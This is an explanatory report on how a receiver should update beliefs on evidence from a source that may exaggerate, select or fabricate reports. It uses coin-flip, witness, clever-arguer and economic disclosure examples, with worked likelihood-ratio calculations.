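# Updating on evidence from a source that may exaggerate, select or lie

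## Updating on a report instead of a fact

When evidence comes from someone who may have exaggerated it, selected it from a larger set or made it up, how far should it change a belief? Juries face this problem with witnesses, doctors face it with drug trials funded by the manufacturer, and newspaper readers face it almost every day. Philosophers study it as part of the theory of testimony, statisticians as a matter of selectively reported or missing data, and economists as communication between parties with different interests. In this report, the source is the party who reports the evidence, and the receiver is the party who hears the report and revises a belief.

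A receiver can estimate how likely the source was to make this report if the claim is true and how likely if it is false, then use Bayes' rule to update on the comparison. This approach lies between trusting the source and ignoring it.

### Bayes' rule on one coin

Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how evidence should change a probability. Its odds form, as in the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule*, is

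posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The prior odds compare a hypothesis with its rival before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, describes a coin that is equally likely to be one of two kinds. The heads-leaning kind lands heads 2/3 of the time and the tails-leaning kind 1/3 of the time. One head therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2 (2/3 divided by 1/3) in favour of the heads-leaning kind, and one tail has a ratio of 1/2. The flips are independent once the kind of coin is fixed, so the ratios multiply. Someone who watches three heads in a row moves from even odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9 that the coin leans heads.

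Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends using logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, to get a feel for the strength of evidence. In base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. Each head is one bit for the heads-leaning coin, each tail is one bit against it, and evidence that is equally probable either way is worth zero bits.

### From the fact to the report

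Now suppose the receiver never sees the coin. A source watches three flips and reports three heads. A receiver who moves to odds of 8 to 1 is updating at face value, which means treating the report as if he had observed its content himself. In experiments that Benjamin Enke describes in *What you see*, a substantial fraction of participants reasoned this way, considering only the information right in front of them.

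What the receiver has observed, however, is an announcement. The probability he needs is the probability of the announcement under each hypothesis, and that depends on what the source might have seen and on what the source would have said in each case:

P(r | H) = Σ P(r | x) × P(x | H), summed over every x the source might have seen.

H is the hypothesis, x is one possible observation by the source, and r is the report, which includes conspicuous omissions and may be silence. P(x | H) is the likelihood a direct observer would use, and it accounts for honest mistakes of perception. P(r | x), the reporting rule, is the probability that a source who observed x issues report r. The receiver computes the sum for the hypothesis and for its rival, then divides the first result by the second. The formula assumes that the source knows about H only through x, so x must include any inside knowledge.

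In an exercise from Liang's *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a news source passes on every favourable signal and changes an unfavourable one into a favourable one with probability λ. If the source reports single flips of the coin this way, with heads as the favourable signal, a report of "heads" can come from a real head or an altered tail. Its probability is 2/3 + λ/3 if the coin is heads-leaning and 1/3 + 2λ/3 if it is tails-leaning, which gives a likelihood ratio of (2 + λ)/(1 + 2λ). The ratio falls from 2 when the source is honest (λ = 0) to 1 when it always reports "heads" (λ = 1). At λ = 1/2 the ratio is 5/4, or about a third of a bit. Three such reports bring the odds to 125 to 64, slightly under 2 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 when the reports are taken at face value.

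Updating this way, by the likelihood of the report under an assumed reporting rule, is called discounting. It does not always weaken the evidence. A report of "tails" from the same source keeps its full likelihood ratio of 1/2, because this source never reports a head as a tail.

Knowing how often a source tells the truth is not enough to work out how strongly its report counts as evidence. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed why in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), where he treated the witness's announcement as the observed event. Suppose someone draws one number from an urn of a thousand, and a witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces number 79. If 79 was drawn, the chance of that announcement is 9/10. If it was not, the witness has to lie and also pick 79 from 999 possible lies, which has a chance of 1/10 × 1/999. The likelihood ratio is 8,991, which turns prior odds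 of 1 to 999 into odds of 9 to 1 that 79 was drawn.

Laplace then gave the witness a stake in number 79, so that one lie in nine names it. The ratio drops to 81, and the probability that 79 came up falls from 90 percent to 7.5 percent. Even if the stake makes the witness certain to announce 79 when it is drawn, the probability cannot exceed 10/121, or about 8 percent. In another example, the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who sees a black ball and lies can only say "white", so if the witness is still truthful nine times in ten, the ratio for that announcement is 9. The probability that the ball was white is then still less than 1 percent.

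The philosopher Lydia McGrew works with the same quantity today. In *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (2025), she considers a fair lottery with 100 tickets and a witness who has a 75 percent chance of speaking truly. She finds a likelihood ratio of 297 for the number he names, since a false report could have named any of the 99 losing numbers. Dividing 75 percent by 25 percent would have given 3. In all of these cases, the ratio depends mostly on its denominator, the probability that the source would make the report if it were false, and that probability depends on which falsehoods the source would choose.

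Taking a report at face value can give the wrong probability even when the report is true. *Robust Probability Updating* (Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) describes a case in which someone throws a fair die and truthfully announces that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4}. Taking the announcement at face value gives a probability of 1/4 for a 3. But suppose the thrower's only other possible announcement was {3, 4, 5, 6}, and he picks between the two at random after a 3 or a 4. Out of 6,000 throws, he will announce the first set about 3,000 times, and about 500 of those throws will be 3s, so the correct probability is 1/6.

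Grünwald and Halpern state in *Updating Probabilities* that taking a true report of this kind at face value gives the right answer exactly when the source was equally likely to make the report in every state of the world that fits it. The die violates this condition because a 1 forces the first announcement and a 3 does not. The same condition matters in the Monty Hall puzzle, where a contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 2, which is empty. According to Read the Sequences, the contestant should switch if the host always opens an empty door, gains nothing by switching if the host opens door 2 regardless, and should certainly stay if the host opens a door only when the first pick was right.

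Whether such cases count against Bayesian conditioning itself depends partly on how they are presented. Hutchison (1999), in *What Are Conditional Probabilities Conditional Upon?*, rejects a traditional reading of conditional probability, arguing that the weight of evidence varies with how it was delivered. Van Ommen and colleagues keep conditioning and blame the model, which left out the thrower's rule. Both accounts lead the receiver to condition on how the information arrived as well as on its content.

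### Exaggeration, filtering and fabrication

Most distortions in reporting rules are of three kinds. Exaggeration is reporting a real result as stronger than it was. Filtering is reporting only true results, selected because they support one side. Fabrication is reporting results that the source never observed.

A company selling a drug exaggerates if 54 percent of patients improved in its trial and it announces 60 percent. It filters the evidence if it runs two trials, one encouraging and one not, and accurately publishes only the encouraging one. It fabricates evidence if it publishes results from a trial it never ran.

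The borders between exaggeration, filtering and fabrication are less clear. Rounding 54.6 to 55 is harmless if the company also rounds 54.4 down, but always rounding up is a small exaggeration. Omitting the bad trial is filtering as long as the company makes no claim about how many trials it ran. If it adds that the published trial was the only one, it has stated a falsehood. A company that treated 20 patients and reports 200 has either exaggerated a trial or fabricated 180 patients, depending on whether the trial or the patient is the unit. Liang's news source is also a borderline case, because there was a real signal behind each altered report, but the public heard a different one.

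The formula does not need the labels, only P(r | x). They are still useful, because each kind leaves a different trace in that factor. Under pure filtering, every report is a true part of what the source saw, so the receiver can rely on the content and has to reason about the remainder. Under exaggeration the report still moves with the observation, and some of the original strength may be recoverable. A source who fabricates without regard to the facts breaks the link altogether: P(r | x) is the same for every x, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the receiver should not move. (A source who invents data only when the real data disappoint is a different matter, since the report then depends on the facts again.)

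### Bias and noise

Sources also make innocent mistakes. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, distinguishes bias from imprecision in its handbook for reviewers. Bias is systematic error, so many replications of the same study would reach the wrong answer on average. Imprecision is random error, which makes the results of replications vary.

A report can be biased without anyone intending it. If a scale reads two kilograms heavy, the correction is the same whether the scale is faulty or a dishonest grocer set it that way. Deliberate bias deserves separate attention mainly because a person, unlike a scale, can change the reporting rule after learning that others correct for it.

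Random errors tend to cancel because they fall on both sides of the truth. If independent reports scatter by about 10 points around the true value, the average of 100 of them scatters by about 1 point. If every report is also shifted up by 5 points, the average stays about 5 points too high however many reports are included. Its scatter keeps shrinking as reports are added, so a receiver who judges accuracy only by that scatter will become very confident in the wrong number.

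The coin shows the same contrast in bits. Suppose it is tails-leaning and a typical run of 300 flips gives 100 heads and 200 tails. Anyone who watches the flips gains 100 bits of evidence for the truth. A careless source who mixes up one flip in four, in either direction, will report about 125 heads and 175 tails. A receiver who takes these reports at face value gains 50 bits for the truth. He is overconfident, since the correct figure is about 24, but he still favors the truth, and further reports will tend to keep him there. A slanted source who turns half of all tails into heads will report about 200 heads and 100 tails, which gives the same receiver 100 bits for the wrong conclusion. If the slanted source turns more than a quarter of tails into heads (λ > 1/4), further reports will tend to make a receiver who takes them at face value more certain of a falsehood.

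Averaging many reports cancels their random errors only if those errors are independent. Reports that all pass through one faulty instrument share its error, however many there are. Selection can also turn noise into bias. If a source honestly runs twenty small, noisy trials and publishes only the best result, the published figure will tend to be too high even though the source altered no data.

### Three questions

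To do better than taking reports at face value, a receiver needs a reporting rule to put into the formula. The easiest case is when he knows the rule, though how much of the original evidence he can recover still depends on what the rule is. If every figure is 5 points too high, he can subtract 5 and lose nothing. But if the source reports half of all tails as heads, a reported head gives him a likelihood ratio of only 5/4 even when he knows λ exactly, whereas a head he saw himself would give 2.

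The receiver usually does not know the source's rule for choosing what to report, and he may not be able to learn it. The slanted source with a tails-leaning coin and an honest source with a heads-leaning coin both say "heads" two times in three, so he cannot tell them apart by counting reports. Grünwald and Halpern point to a more basic obstacle, which is that a receiver may not be able to list what a source could have said until he has heard what it did say.

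Trying to correct for a source's bias may not improve the receiver's beliefs. If he assumes the wrong reporting rule, he can discount an honest source so heavily that he learns nothing from it, or discount a dishonest one too little and think he has corrected for the problem. A source that expects a discount may also inflate its reports to compensate.

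## Filtered evidence when the filter is known

The same true statement can be anything from strong evidence for a hypothesis to strong evidence against it, depending on how the source chose what to report. A receiver who knows the source's rule for choosing can calculate how strongly the report supports or counts against the hypothesis.

### Three heads out of ten

The coin from the previous section lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time. Someone flips it ten times and announces that the 4th, 6th and 9th flips came up heads. On Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin leans heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report. Zack M. Davis (2019) calculates the probability for two of these selection methods in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*.

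Suppose the source decided before the first flip that it would report on flips 4, 6 and 9, whatever they showed. Its choice has nothing to do with the results, so the receiver can treat the three heads as if he had watched them land. That gives odds of 8 to 1 for the heads-leaning coin, as before.

Now suppose the source reports every head and no tails. The receiver can infer that the other seven flips were tails. There are three bits of evidence for the heads-leaning coin and seven against it, so the likelihood ratio is 2^(3−7) and the odds are 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 percent.

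A source that can report only three flips and wants the coin to look heads-leaning would report three heads if it could. If it picks at random when there are more than three, the receiver learns only that the ten flips included at least three heads. The chance of two or fewer heads is the sum of the chances of no heads, one head and two heads, which is (1 + 20 + 180)/3^10, or 0.3 percent, for the heads-leaning coin and (1,024 + 5,120 + 11,520)/3^10, or 29.9 percent, for the tails-leaning coin. The likelihood ratio for the report is therefore 0.997/0.701, about 1.4, which is half a bit of evidence that the coin is heads-leaning.

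The odds depend on the source picking at random. A source that instead reports the first three heads in its record also reveals that flips 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 were tails, which makes the odds 1 to 8.

Davis concludes that selective reporting will never mislead a Bayesian who knows the selection rule, but can badly mislead one who is mistaken about it. "Never" has to mean that his probabilities are right on average, since even ten flips he watches himself can mislead him by bad luck. The danger of mistaking the rule grows with the amount of material the source can select from. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99 percent of the time. Ten thousand flips will yield about 100 tails, and a source can report only those. If the rival hypothesis is a coin that lands tails 99 percent of the time, each tail favors the rival by a likelihood ratio of 99. A receiver who takes the 100 tails at face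 value gets more than 660 bits of evidence for the wrong coin, even though every report is true.

Because the trouble comes from not knowing the rule, Davis recommends that people who have to filter say how they do it. In Davis's example, a city's residents punish anyone who reports fewer than three "green" facts, which suit the dominant party, for every "blue" one. Nine facts bear on a decision, of which three are green, three blue and three neutral. Partisans never mention the blue ones. Honest residents who stay within the limit can each report one blue fact, and because they choose different ones, all three are reported, though a third as often as the others. Davis calculates each debate's entropy, a measure of how evenly people spread their attention over the facts, and gets 2.58 for the partisans, 3.03 for the honest residents and 3.17 for full reporting.

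Davis chose these assumptions to keep the arithmetic easy, and the scores mean little outside the example. The contrast between the two filters applies more widely. A listener who knows about the limit can recover the true proportions by counting each mention of a blue fact three times, but reweighting cannot restore facts that nobody mentions.

Openness about the filter can also change what a source chooses to report. *Persuading with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2021) models a source that has several true observations, each equal to the state of the world plus noise, and can pass on only one. If the receiver can see the source's selection rule, the source does best with an unbiased and maximally informative rule, however much their aims differ. If the receiver cannot see the rule, the source is tempted to pick an extreme observation. The receiver expects this and corrects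 for it, so the source does not shift the receiver's beliefs on average, but extreme observations can be much less precise, and both sides lose. The receiver may reasonably prefer a poorly informed source with the same aims to an expert with different ones.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) shows that selection the receiver anticipates can raise or lower the accuracy of an experiment, depending on how the data are distributed, and that it raises accuracy when the noise is normal. If a source takes two measurements with normal noise, each with a standard error of 1, and always reports the higher, a receiver who knows this can subtract 0.56 from the reported value to correct for the bias. The resulting estimate has a standard error of about 0.83, compared with 1 for a measurement picked at random.

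### The clever arguer

In ordinary life, advocates often filter the evidence people see. In Yudkowsky's example, a clever arguer's job is to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids him to lie but lets him leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. If the receiver raises his probability for every such sign and never lowers it, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make him believe anything.

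In the comments on the Read the Sequences essay, Tom Breton suggested that a receiver who knows a clever arguer is involved should start from a lower probability and let the arguments raise it. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that the probability should start at 1/2, rise with each point the arguer makes, and drop sharply when he stops, because the receiver learns only then that no more points are coming. Another commenter supported this with a thought experiment in which lightning kills the arguer just as he is about to begin. The receiver has then learned almost nothing about the box and should stay at about 1/2.

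The same thing happens with the ten flips. Suppose the source counts off its heads one at a time, without saying which flips they were, and says when it has finished. After the third head, the odds are 1.4 to 1 for the heads-leaning coin, because the receiver knows only that there were at least three heads. After the sixth, they are about 10 to 1. If the source then says it has finished, they fall to 4 to 1, because the receiver learns that the other four flips were tails. If it had finished after five heads, the odds would be even, and after three they would be 1 to 16.

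A one-sided case should raise belief in its claim only if it is stronger than the case the arguer could have made from evenly balanced evidence. A weak argument for a claim can therefore rightly lower belief in it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect when they find it in people. The receiver needs to know which side the arguer is on, because, as one commenter pointed out, a weak case for box A might come from someone paid by box B's owner.

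Yudkowsky also warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. A receiver discounts filtered evidence to allow for unseen facts that probably point the other way. But Yudkowsky argues that someone who gets annoyed by a contrary argument usually knows the strongest points on his own side already. He has counted those points once, and the opponent's argument gives him no reason to think there are others he hasn't heard, so he should still treat a fact like the blue stamp as evidence. How far this applies depends on how well he knows his own side's case, and annoyance is a poor test of that. Someone who is new to the subject and has heard only one side has much better grounds for a discount.

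Courts deal with filtering by hearing two advocates with opposite filters, so that someone has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky considers this almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, but less promising when there are many.

Even with two sides, the receiver has to know how many observations each advocate had to choose from. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, give an example in which every observation is either a 9, with probability 1/5, or a 4, with probability 4/5, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high figure and shows 9s, and the other shows 4s. A receiver who sees equal numbers of each and averages them gets 6.5, because she can't see how rare the 9s are. Cao and Sun propose giving both sides the same number of slots in advance, one for each observation, and leaving a slot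 empty when a side withholds that observation. With many observations, the high side fills about a fifth of its slots and the low side about four fifths, so the average of what they show is close to 5.

### A discount for the number of choices

Often the receiver knows that a source chose its facts to persuade him, and roughly which facts it had to choose from, but not the exact rule it used to choose them. He can still set an upper bound on how easily the selection could mislead him.

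An answer is strong if its likelihood ratio at face value is at least r in favour of hypothesis H. If the source did not choose the question (for example, how one particular set of tosses came out), the probability of a strong answer when H is false is at most 1/r. This is because each strong answer is at least r times less probable if H is false than if H is true, and the total probability of the strong answers if H is true is at most 1. If the source can instead look at the answers to K different questions and report whichever it likes, the probability that at least one of them is strong when H is false is at most K/r.

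Suppose also that if H is true, the source is almost certain to come up with a strong answer. The likelihood ratio for the fact that it has produced one is then at least about r/K. In bits, this is

log2 r − log2 K.

The receiver takes the face value of the evidence and subtracts the base-2 logarithm of the number of options the source had, so doubling the options lowers the result by one bit. Statisticians make a similar adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, when they multiply a p-value by the number of tests they ran.

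*Deception by cherry picking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which someone tosses the coin 2,000 times and a source shows the receiver 100 of the tosses, of which 70 are heads. Taken at face value, the 70 heads and 30 tails provide 40 bits of evidence for the heads-leaning coin, or odds of about a trillion to one.

If the source could pick any 100 tosses, K is the number of ways to choose 100 things out of 2,000, and its logarithm is about 570 bits. Subtracting this from the 40 bits leaves about −530. The negative result means only that the limit K/r is above 1 and so rules nothing out; it does not count against the heads-leaning coin. A tails-leaning coin will land heads about 667 times in 2,000 tosses, so the source could have found 70 heads and 30 tails whichever coin it had.

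If the source had to show 100 consecutive tosses, the run could start in only 1,901 places. Allowing for that choice subtracts about 11 bits (log2 1,901), leaving about 29 bits of evidence, or odds of more than 500 million to one.

This conclusion depends on the condition that the report is likely if the hypothesis is true. A source that always argues for heads meets it. A heads-leaning coin averages 67 heads per 100 tosses, and 2,000 tosses will almost certainly include a run of 100 with at least 70. If the chance of such a report under the hypothesis were only 1/8, the receiver would have to subtract another three bits. And if the source wants him to be wrong, and argues for heads only when the coin leans tails, the rule fails altogether. A receiver who was sure of this motive would have to conclude from the run of heads that the coin leans tails. (In practice, so striking a run should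 make him doubt that he has understood the source's motive.)

The post conjectures a more general theorem, that even when an adversary supplied the data, a receiver should raise his log-odds by at least the logarithm of the likelihood ratio minus the minimum description length of the data, give or take a constant. Minimum description length is the length in bits of the shortest exact description. This is similar to the discount for choices, because only 2^L descriptions are L bits long, so a selection that takes L bits to describe is one of about 2^L. "Tosses 801 to 900" is a shorter description than a list of 100 scattered tosses. With description length, the receiver also doesn't have to list the source's options beforehand.

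Taken literally, though, the conjecture imposes too large a penalty. A full description of the data has to record which of the 100 tosses were heads, and with 70 heads and 30 tails that usually takes about 88 bits, more than twice as many bits as the evidence the data provide. The penalty should count only the bits needed to describe the choice. The conjecture also omits the condition that the report be likely under the hypothesis, and the source that argues only for falsehoods is a counterexample.

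Yudkowsky holds elsewhere that an experimenter's rule for when to stop collecting data is irrelevant to what the data show. That view is compatible with the post, although a commenter saw a contradiction. If an experimenter keeps tossing a coin until heads are ahead and then reports every toss, the decision to stop depends only on tosses that the receiver can also see. Its probability given those tosses is the same under both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the likelihood ratio. If the experimenter throws away some runs and reports others, the choice of which runs to report does not cancel.

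### Inference from silence

A receiver who knows what a source could have said can also learn from what it leaves out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport them, and a buyer who can tell when he is withholding something. In some equilibria of this model (situations where each side's behaviour is the best response to the other's), the buyer ignores the salesman, who therefore has no reason to say anything informative. Milgrom sets these aside as unnatural and requires the buyer to draw a conclusion from any report and act on it. In every equilibrium that meets this requirement, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to the economist Sanford Grossman.

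Suppose a product has a grade from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the seller can prove the grade. If buyers took silence to mean an average product, a 3, then sellers with a 4 or a 5 would disclose their grades. Silence would then come only from grades 1 to 3, which average 2, so sellers with a 3 would disclose too. That would leave grades 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also disclose. Economists call this process unravelling, and it ends with buyers reading silence as a 1.

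Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. With ten flips and k = 3, three heads favour the heads-leaning coin by 1.4 to 1, as calculated above. If the source shows two heads and a tail, the buyer can infer that only two of the ten flips were heads. The odds are then 1 to 64, although the same three flips taken at face value would favour the heads-leaning coin by 2 to 1.

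Unravelling breaks down if the source may have no evidence at all. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect the firm's future earnings. As Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, present the model, a manager learns the value of the firm with probability q, and investors cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one who is keeping quiet. The manager discloses only values above a cutoff γ, which is also the value that investors assign to a silent firm. The cutoff solves an equation due to Jung and Kwon:

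(1 − q)/q × (m − γ) = ∫ F(x) dx, taken over all x up to γ.

Here m is the average value of the firm and F(x) is the probability that its value is at most x.

If the value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and q is 1/2, the cutoff is about 41. Managers who know that their firm is worth less than that stay silent, as do managers who know nothing, so silence lowers the investors' estimate from 50 to 41. When q is 0.9 the estimate falls to 24, and when q is 0.99 it falls to 9. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes that full disclosure is the limiting case in which the source is certain to have evidence. To interpret silence, the receiver therefore needs to estimate how likely the source was to have found any evidence.

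A source can sometimes prove that it has disclosed all its results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a source that runs one public experiment and may then run more in private and disclose only the outcomes it likes, as a drug company might with later trials. If the receiver knows that the source can run at most t more experiments, the source can run t uninformative ones and disclose them all, which shows that it has withheld nothing. If the receiver is unsure enough about t, and the source could gain by disclosing selectively, the receiver's suspicion leaves the source with less influence than it would have if it could commit to running no further experiments.

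### Deleting data from a large set

Dye's manager has one piece of evidence or none. Gao (2024), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, studies a source that has a large number of observations and can drop any of them before disclosing the rest. The receiver can verify that the observations are real, but he does not know how many there were originally. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, a source with bad news imitates one with good news by deleting observations until the rest look like a complete dataset from a better state of the world.

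Gao's main example is a rain-forecasting algorithm of either high or low quality. Correct forecasts of a dry day make up 60 percent of a high-quality algorithm's record and 40 percent of a low-quality one's. To make a low-quality algorithm's record look high-quality, its owner has to discard other observations, mostly dry days for which the algorithm predicted rain, and so needs to start with 3/2 as much data. This factor is the largest ratio of any outcome's frequency under high quality to its frequency under low quality. Nothing else about the two distributions affects what the receiver can learn in this equilibrium.

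Since the records he sees all look high-quality, the receiver must judge by their size. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely beforehand, the largest possible dataset has size 1, and sizes near 1/2 are the most common. In Gao's calculation, a record larger than 2/3 must come from a good algorithm, because no bad one has enough data to fake it. With a record of size 1/2, the probability that the algorithm is good is 57 percent. With a record smaller than 1/3, it is 4/13, or 31 percent, well below the initial 50 percent, even though the observations are all real and in exactly the proportions expected of a good algorithm.

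The owner of a good algorithm with little data suffers from this suspicion, while the owner of a bad one with plenty of data benefits from being able to delete some. The outcome approaches full information as the receiver's uncertainty about the original amount of data vanishes. He can't tell from the published proportions alone whether anything is missing, so he needs some idea of how much data there should be. For the coin, the factor is 2, so a source with 2,000 tosses of the tails-leaning coin can typically assemble a record of about 1,000 tosses with the proportions of a heads-leaning coin, but not a longer one.

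### Can a receiver model an honest speaker?

All these calculations assume that the receiver can work out what the source would have said in each possible case. In an essay in LessWrong's *Filtered Evidence* collection, Abram Demski proved that a receiver with computable beliefs cannot always do this consistently, even when the receiver trusts the speaker.

The receiver in the theorem believes that the speaker is honest, so he gives every sentence at least as much probability as he gives to her asserting it at some point. He also gives some probability to every computable pattern of assertions she might make. Suppose she starts to list the theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. As the list grows, his confidence that she will eventually state all of those theorems and nothing else passes 50 percent. He must then give every theorem a probability above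 50 percent, including the ones she has not reached. He must give any sentence that the axioms refute less than 50 percent, because its negation is a theorem. If his probabilities were computable, they would provide a procedure that gives an answer for every sentence and always separates the provable ones from the refutable ones. No such procedure exists, so his probabilities cannot be computable.

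One commenter objected that the problem arises because the receiver has to reason now about everything that an endless process will eventually produce, which has little to do with filtering or honesty. The commenter added that the receiver could not have a perfect model of a dishonest speaker either. Demski replied that each assumption of the theorem is compatible with having a perfect model of the speaker among the hypotheses. Bayesian belief also makes no allowance for consequences that a reasoner has not worked out yet, since a hypothesis that implies a sentence implies it from the start. But Demski agreed that, as research, it would have been better to present the theorem as a negative result about how richly a certain kind of prior can learn.

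The objection seems right about where the difficulty lies. The theorem applies only if the speaker can keep stating mathematical truths forever. With ten coin flips, the receiver can write down all 1,024 possible sequences and what the source would say about each.

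## Exaggeration and lies at an assumed rate

If a source may exaggerate or lie as well as filter, the receiver has to infer what the source observed from what it claims. How much he can recover depends on how the source alters its results and whether he is right about how often it does so.

### Undoing an exaggeration

If the drug company in the earlier example adds 6 points to every result and the receiver knows it, he can subtract the 6 points. If a source doubles every figure, he can halve each one. Both corrections work because no two results lead to the same claim.

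A film reviewer's habit of adding a star to every rating is harder to correct for if the scale stops at five. Readers who know her habit exactly can turn four stars back into three, but they can't tell whether a film she gives five stars deserves four or five.

When a source merges results in this way, the likelihood ratio of the claim falls between the ratios of the results behind it. Suppose a trial comes out strong, weak or negative with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent if the drug works, and 10, 30 and 60 percent if it doesn't. A strong result has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the drug, and a weak one has a ratio of 1. A company that describes both as "strong" will make that claim 80 percent of the time if the drug works and 40 percent of the time if it doesn't, so the claim has a ratio of 2, even when the result really was strong.

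Exaggeration that varies from one report to the next also destroys information. *A Bayesian Model for False Information Belief Impact* (Khajehnejad and Hajimirza, 2018) describes a viewer whose prior belief and doubts about the source both follow normal distributions. If he knows the source's average bias, he can subtract it from the report. The less predictable he thinks the source is, the less weight he gives the report and the more he gives his prior belief.

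In one dimension, the weight on the corrected report is V/(V + S), where V is the variance of his prior belief and S is the variance of the inflation. Suppose he expected about 50 percent of the patients to improve, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the company's inflation averages 6 points, with the same standard deviation. When he hears 60 percent, he subtracts 6 to get 54, then moves halfway from 50 to 54, which gives 52. If the standard deviation of the inflation were 10, he would move only a fifth of the way, to 50.8.

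No method can recover information that the source has destroyed. Liang includes a proof of the statistician David Blackwell's theorem that, whatever decision a person faces, he can do no better on average with a garbled signal than with the original. A garbled signal is one produced from another signal without any further knowledge of the truth. An exaggerated report is a garbled observation in this sense, but it is just as useful as the observation if the receiver can undo the exaggeration exactly, as he can with the 6 points.

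### A source that lies at a known rate

This report earlier used Liang's biased news source with the coin's probabilities. In the original exercise, the world is in state A or state B. Each of the source's independent signals is an *a* with probability 3/4 in state A and 1/4 in state B, and is otherwise a *b*. As before, the source reports every *a* correctly and turns each *b* into an *a* with probability λ.

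The public can hear "a" because the signal was an *a* or because the source altered a *b*:

P("a" | A) = 3/4 + λ/4 = (3 + λ)/4

P("a" | B) = 1/4 + 3λ/4 = (1 + 3λ)/4.

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of (3 + λ)/(1 + 3λ) in favour of A. The ratio falls from 3 for an honest source to 1 for a source that always reports "a".

The public hears "b" only if the signal was a *b* and the source reported it unchanged. This happens with probability (1 − λ)/4 in state A and 3(1 − λ)/4 in state B. The factor 1 − λ cancels, so the likelihood ratio of A to B is 1 to 3, the same as if the public had seen the signal directly. When λ is 1/2, each "a" multiplies the odds on A by 1.4 and each "b" divides them by 3, so one "b" outweighs three "a"s.

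Reports against the source's interest remain equally strong evidence because the bias makes them rarer but no less reliable. The source alters the same fraction of its *b*s in both states and never reports an *a* as "b". If it sometimes did, even by accident, these reports would be weaker evidence, especially from the most biased sources. Suppose the source misreports 5 percent of its *a*s. If it also alters half of its *b*s, a "b" favours state B by about 2.4 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. If it alters 90 percent of them, the ratio is only 1.4 to 1, because so few real *b*s are reported that the accidents make up a large share of the total. An admission from an extremely biased source is therefore strong evidence only if the receiver can rule out accidental misreports.

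A receiver who knows λ will eventually reach the truth as long as λ is below 1, but he needs more reports than he would from an honest source. Each report from an honest source provides an average of 0.79 bits of evidence for the true state. When λ is 1/2, the average is 0.29 bits if B is true and 0.23 bits if A is true, so he needs roughly three times as many reports to become equally confident.

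### Assuming the wrong rate

Suppose the receiver is certain that λ is 1/2, but he is mistaken. Statisticians call his model misspecified because it assigns zero probability to the process that produces the reports.

If a fraction f of the reports are "a", the logarithm of his odds on A changes by an average of

f × ln(7/5) − (1 − f) × ln 3

per report. This is zero when f = ln 3/(ln 3 + ln(7/5)), which is about 0.766. In the long run, he becomes certain of A if more than 76.6 percent of the reports are "a", and certain of B if fewer are.

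If B is true, the real share of "a" reports is (1 + 3λ)/4, which is above 0.766 when λ is above about 0.69. The receiver then becomes certain of A, because the source lies more often than he assumed. If λ is 0.8, 100 reports typically contain 85 "a"s and 15 "b"s, and his odds on A reach about 180,000 to 1.

If A is true, the real share of "a" reports is (3 + λ)/4, which is below 0.766 when λ is below about 0.06. A receiver who hears from an almost honest source therefore becomes certain of B, even though A is true. For example, a fully honest source reports "b" a quarter of the time in state A, and a receiver who took its reports at face value would correctly favor A. But this receiver believes that the source hides half of its *b*s, so he infers that there are many more than it reports. After a typical hundred reports, he gives odds of 9 to 1 on B, and after a thousand, nearly 5 billion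 to 1.

The same calculation gives the danger zones for other assumptions about λ:

| Rate the receiver assumes | If B is true, he becomes certain of A when the real rate is above | If A is true, he becomes certain of B when the real rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (face value) | 0.33 | never |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Assuming too high a rate can mislead the receiver, just as assuming too low a rate can. A receiver who assumes a rate of 0.75 will reach the wrong conclusion about state A even if the source alters half of its unfavourable signals. But the assumption doesn't have to be accurate. In this example, an honest source can mislead the receiver only if he assumes a rate above about 0.47. If he assumes 0.45, he will reach the truth for any real rate from 0 to 0.65, which is almost twice the range for which he would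 reach it by taking reports at face value. His odds along the way will still be wrong, and he may be far too confident or not confident enough.

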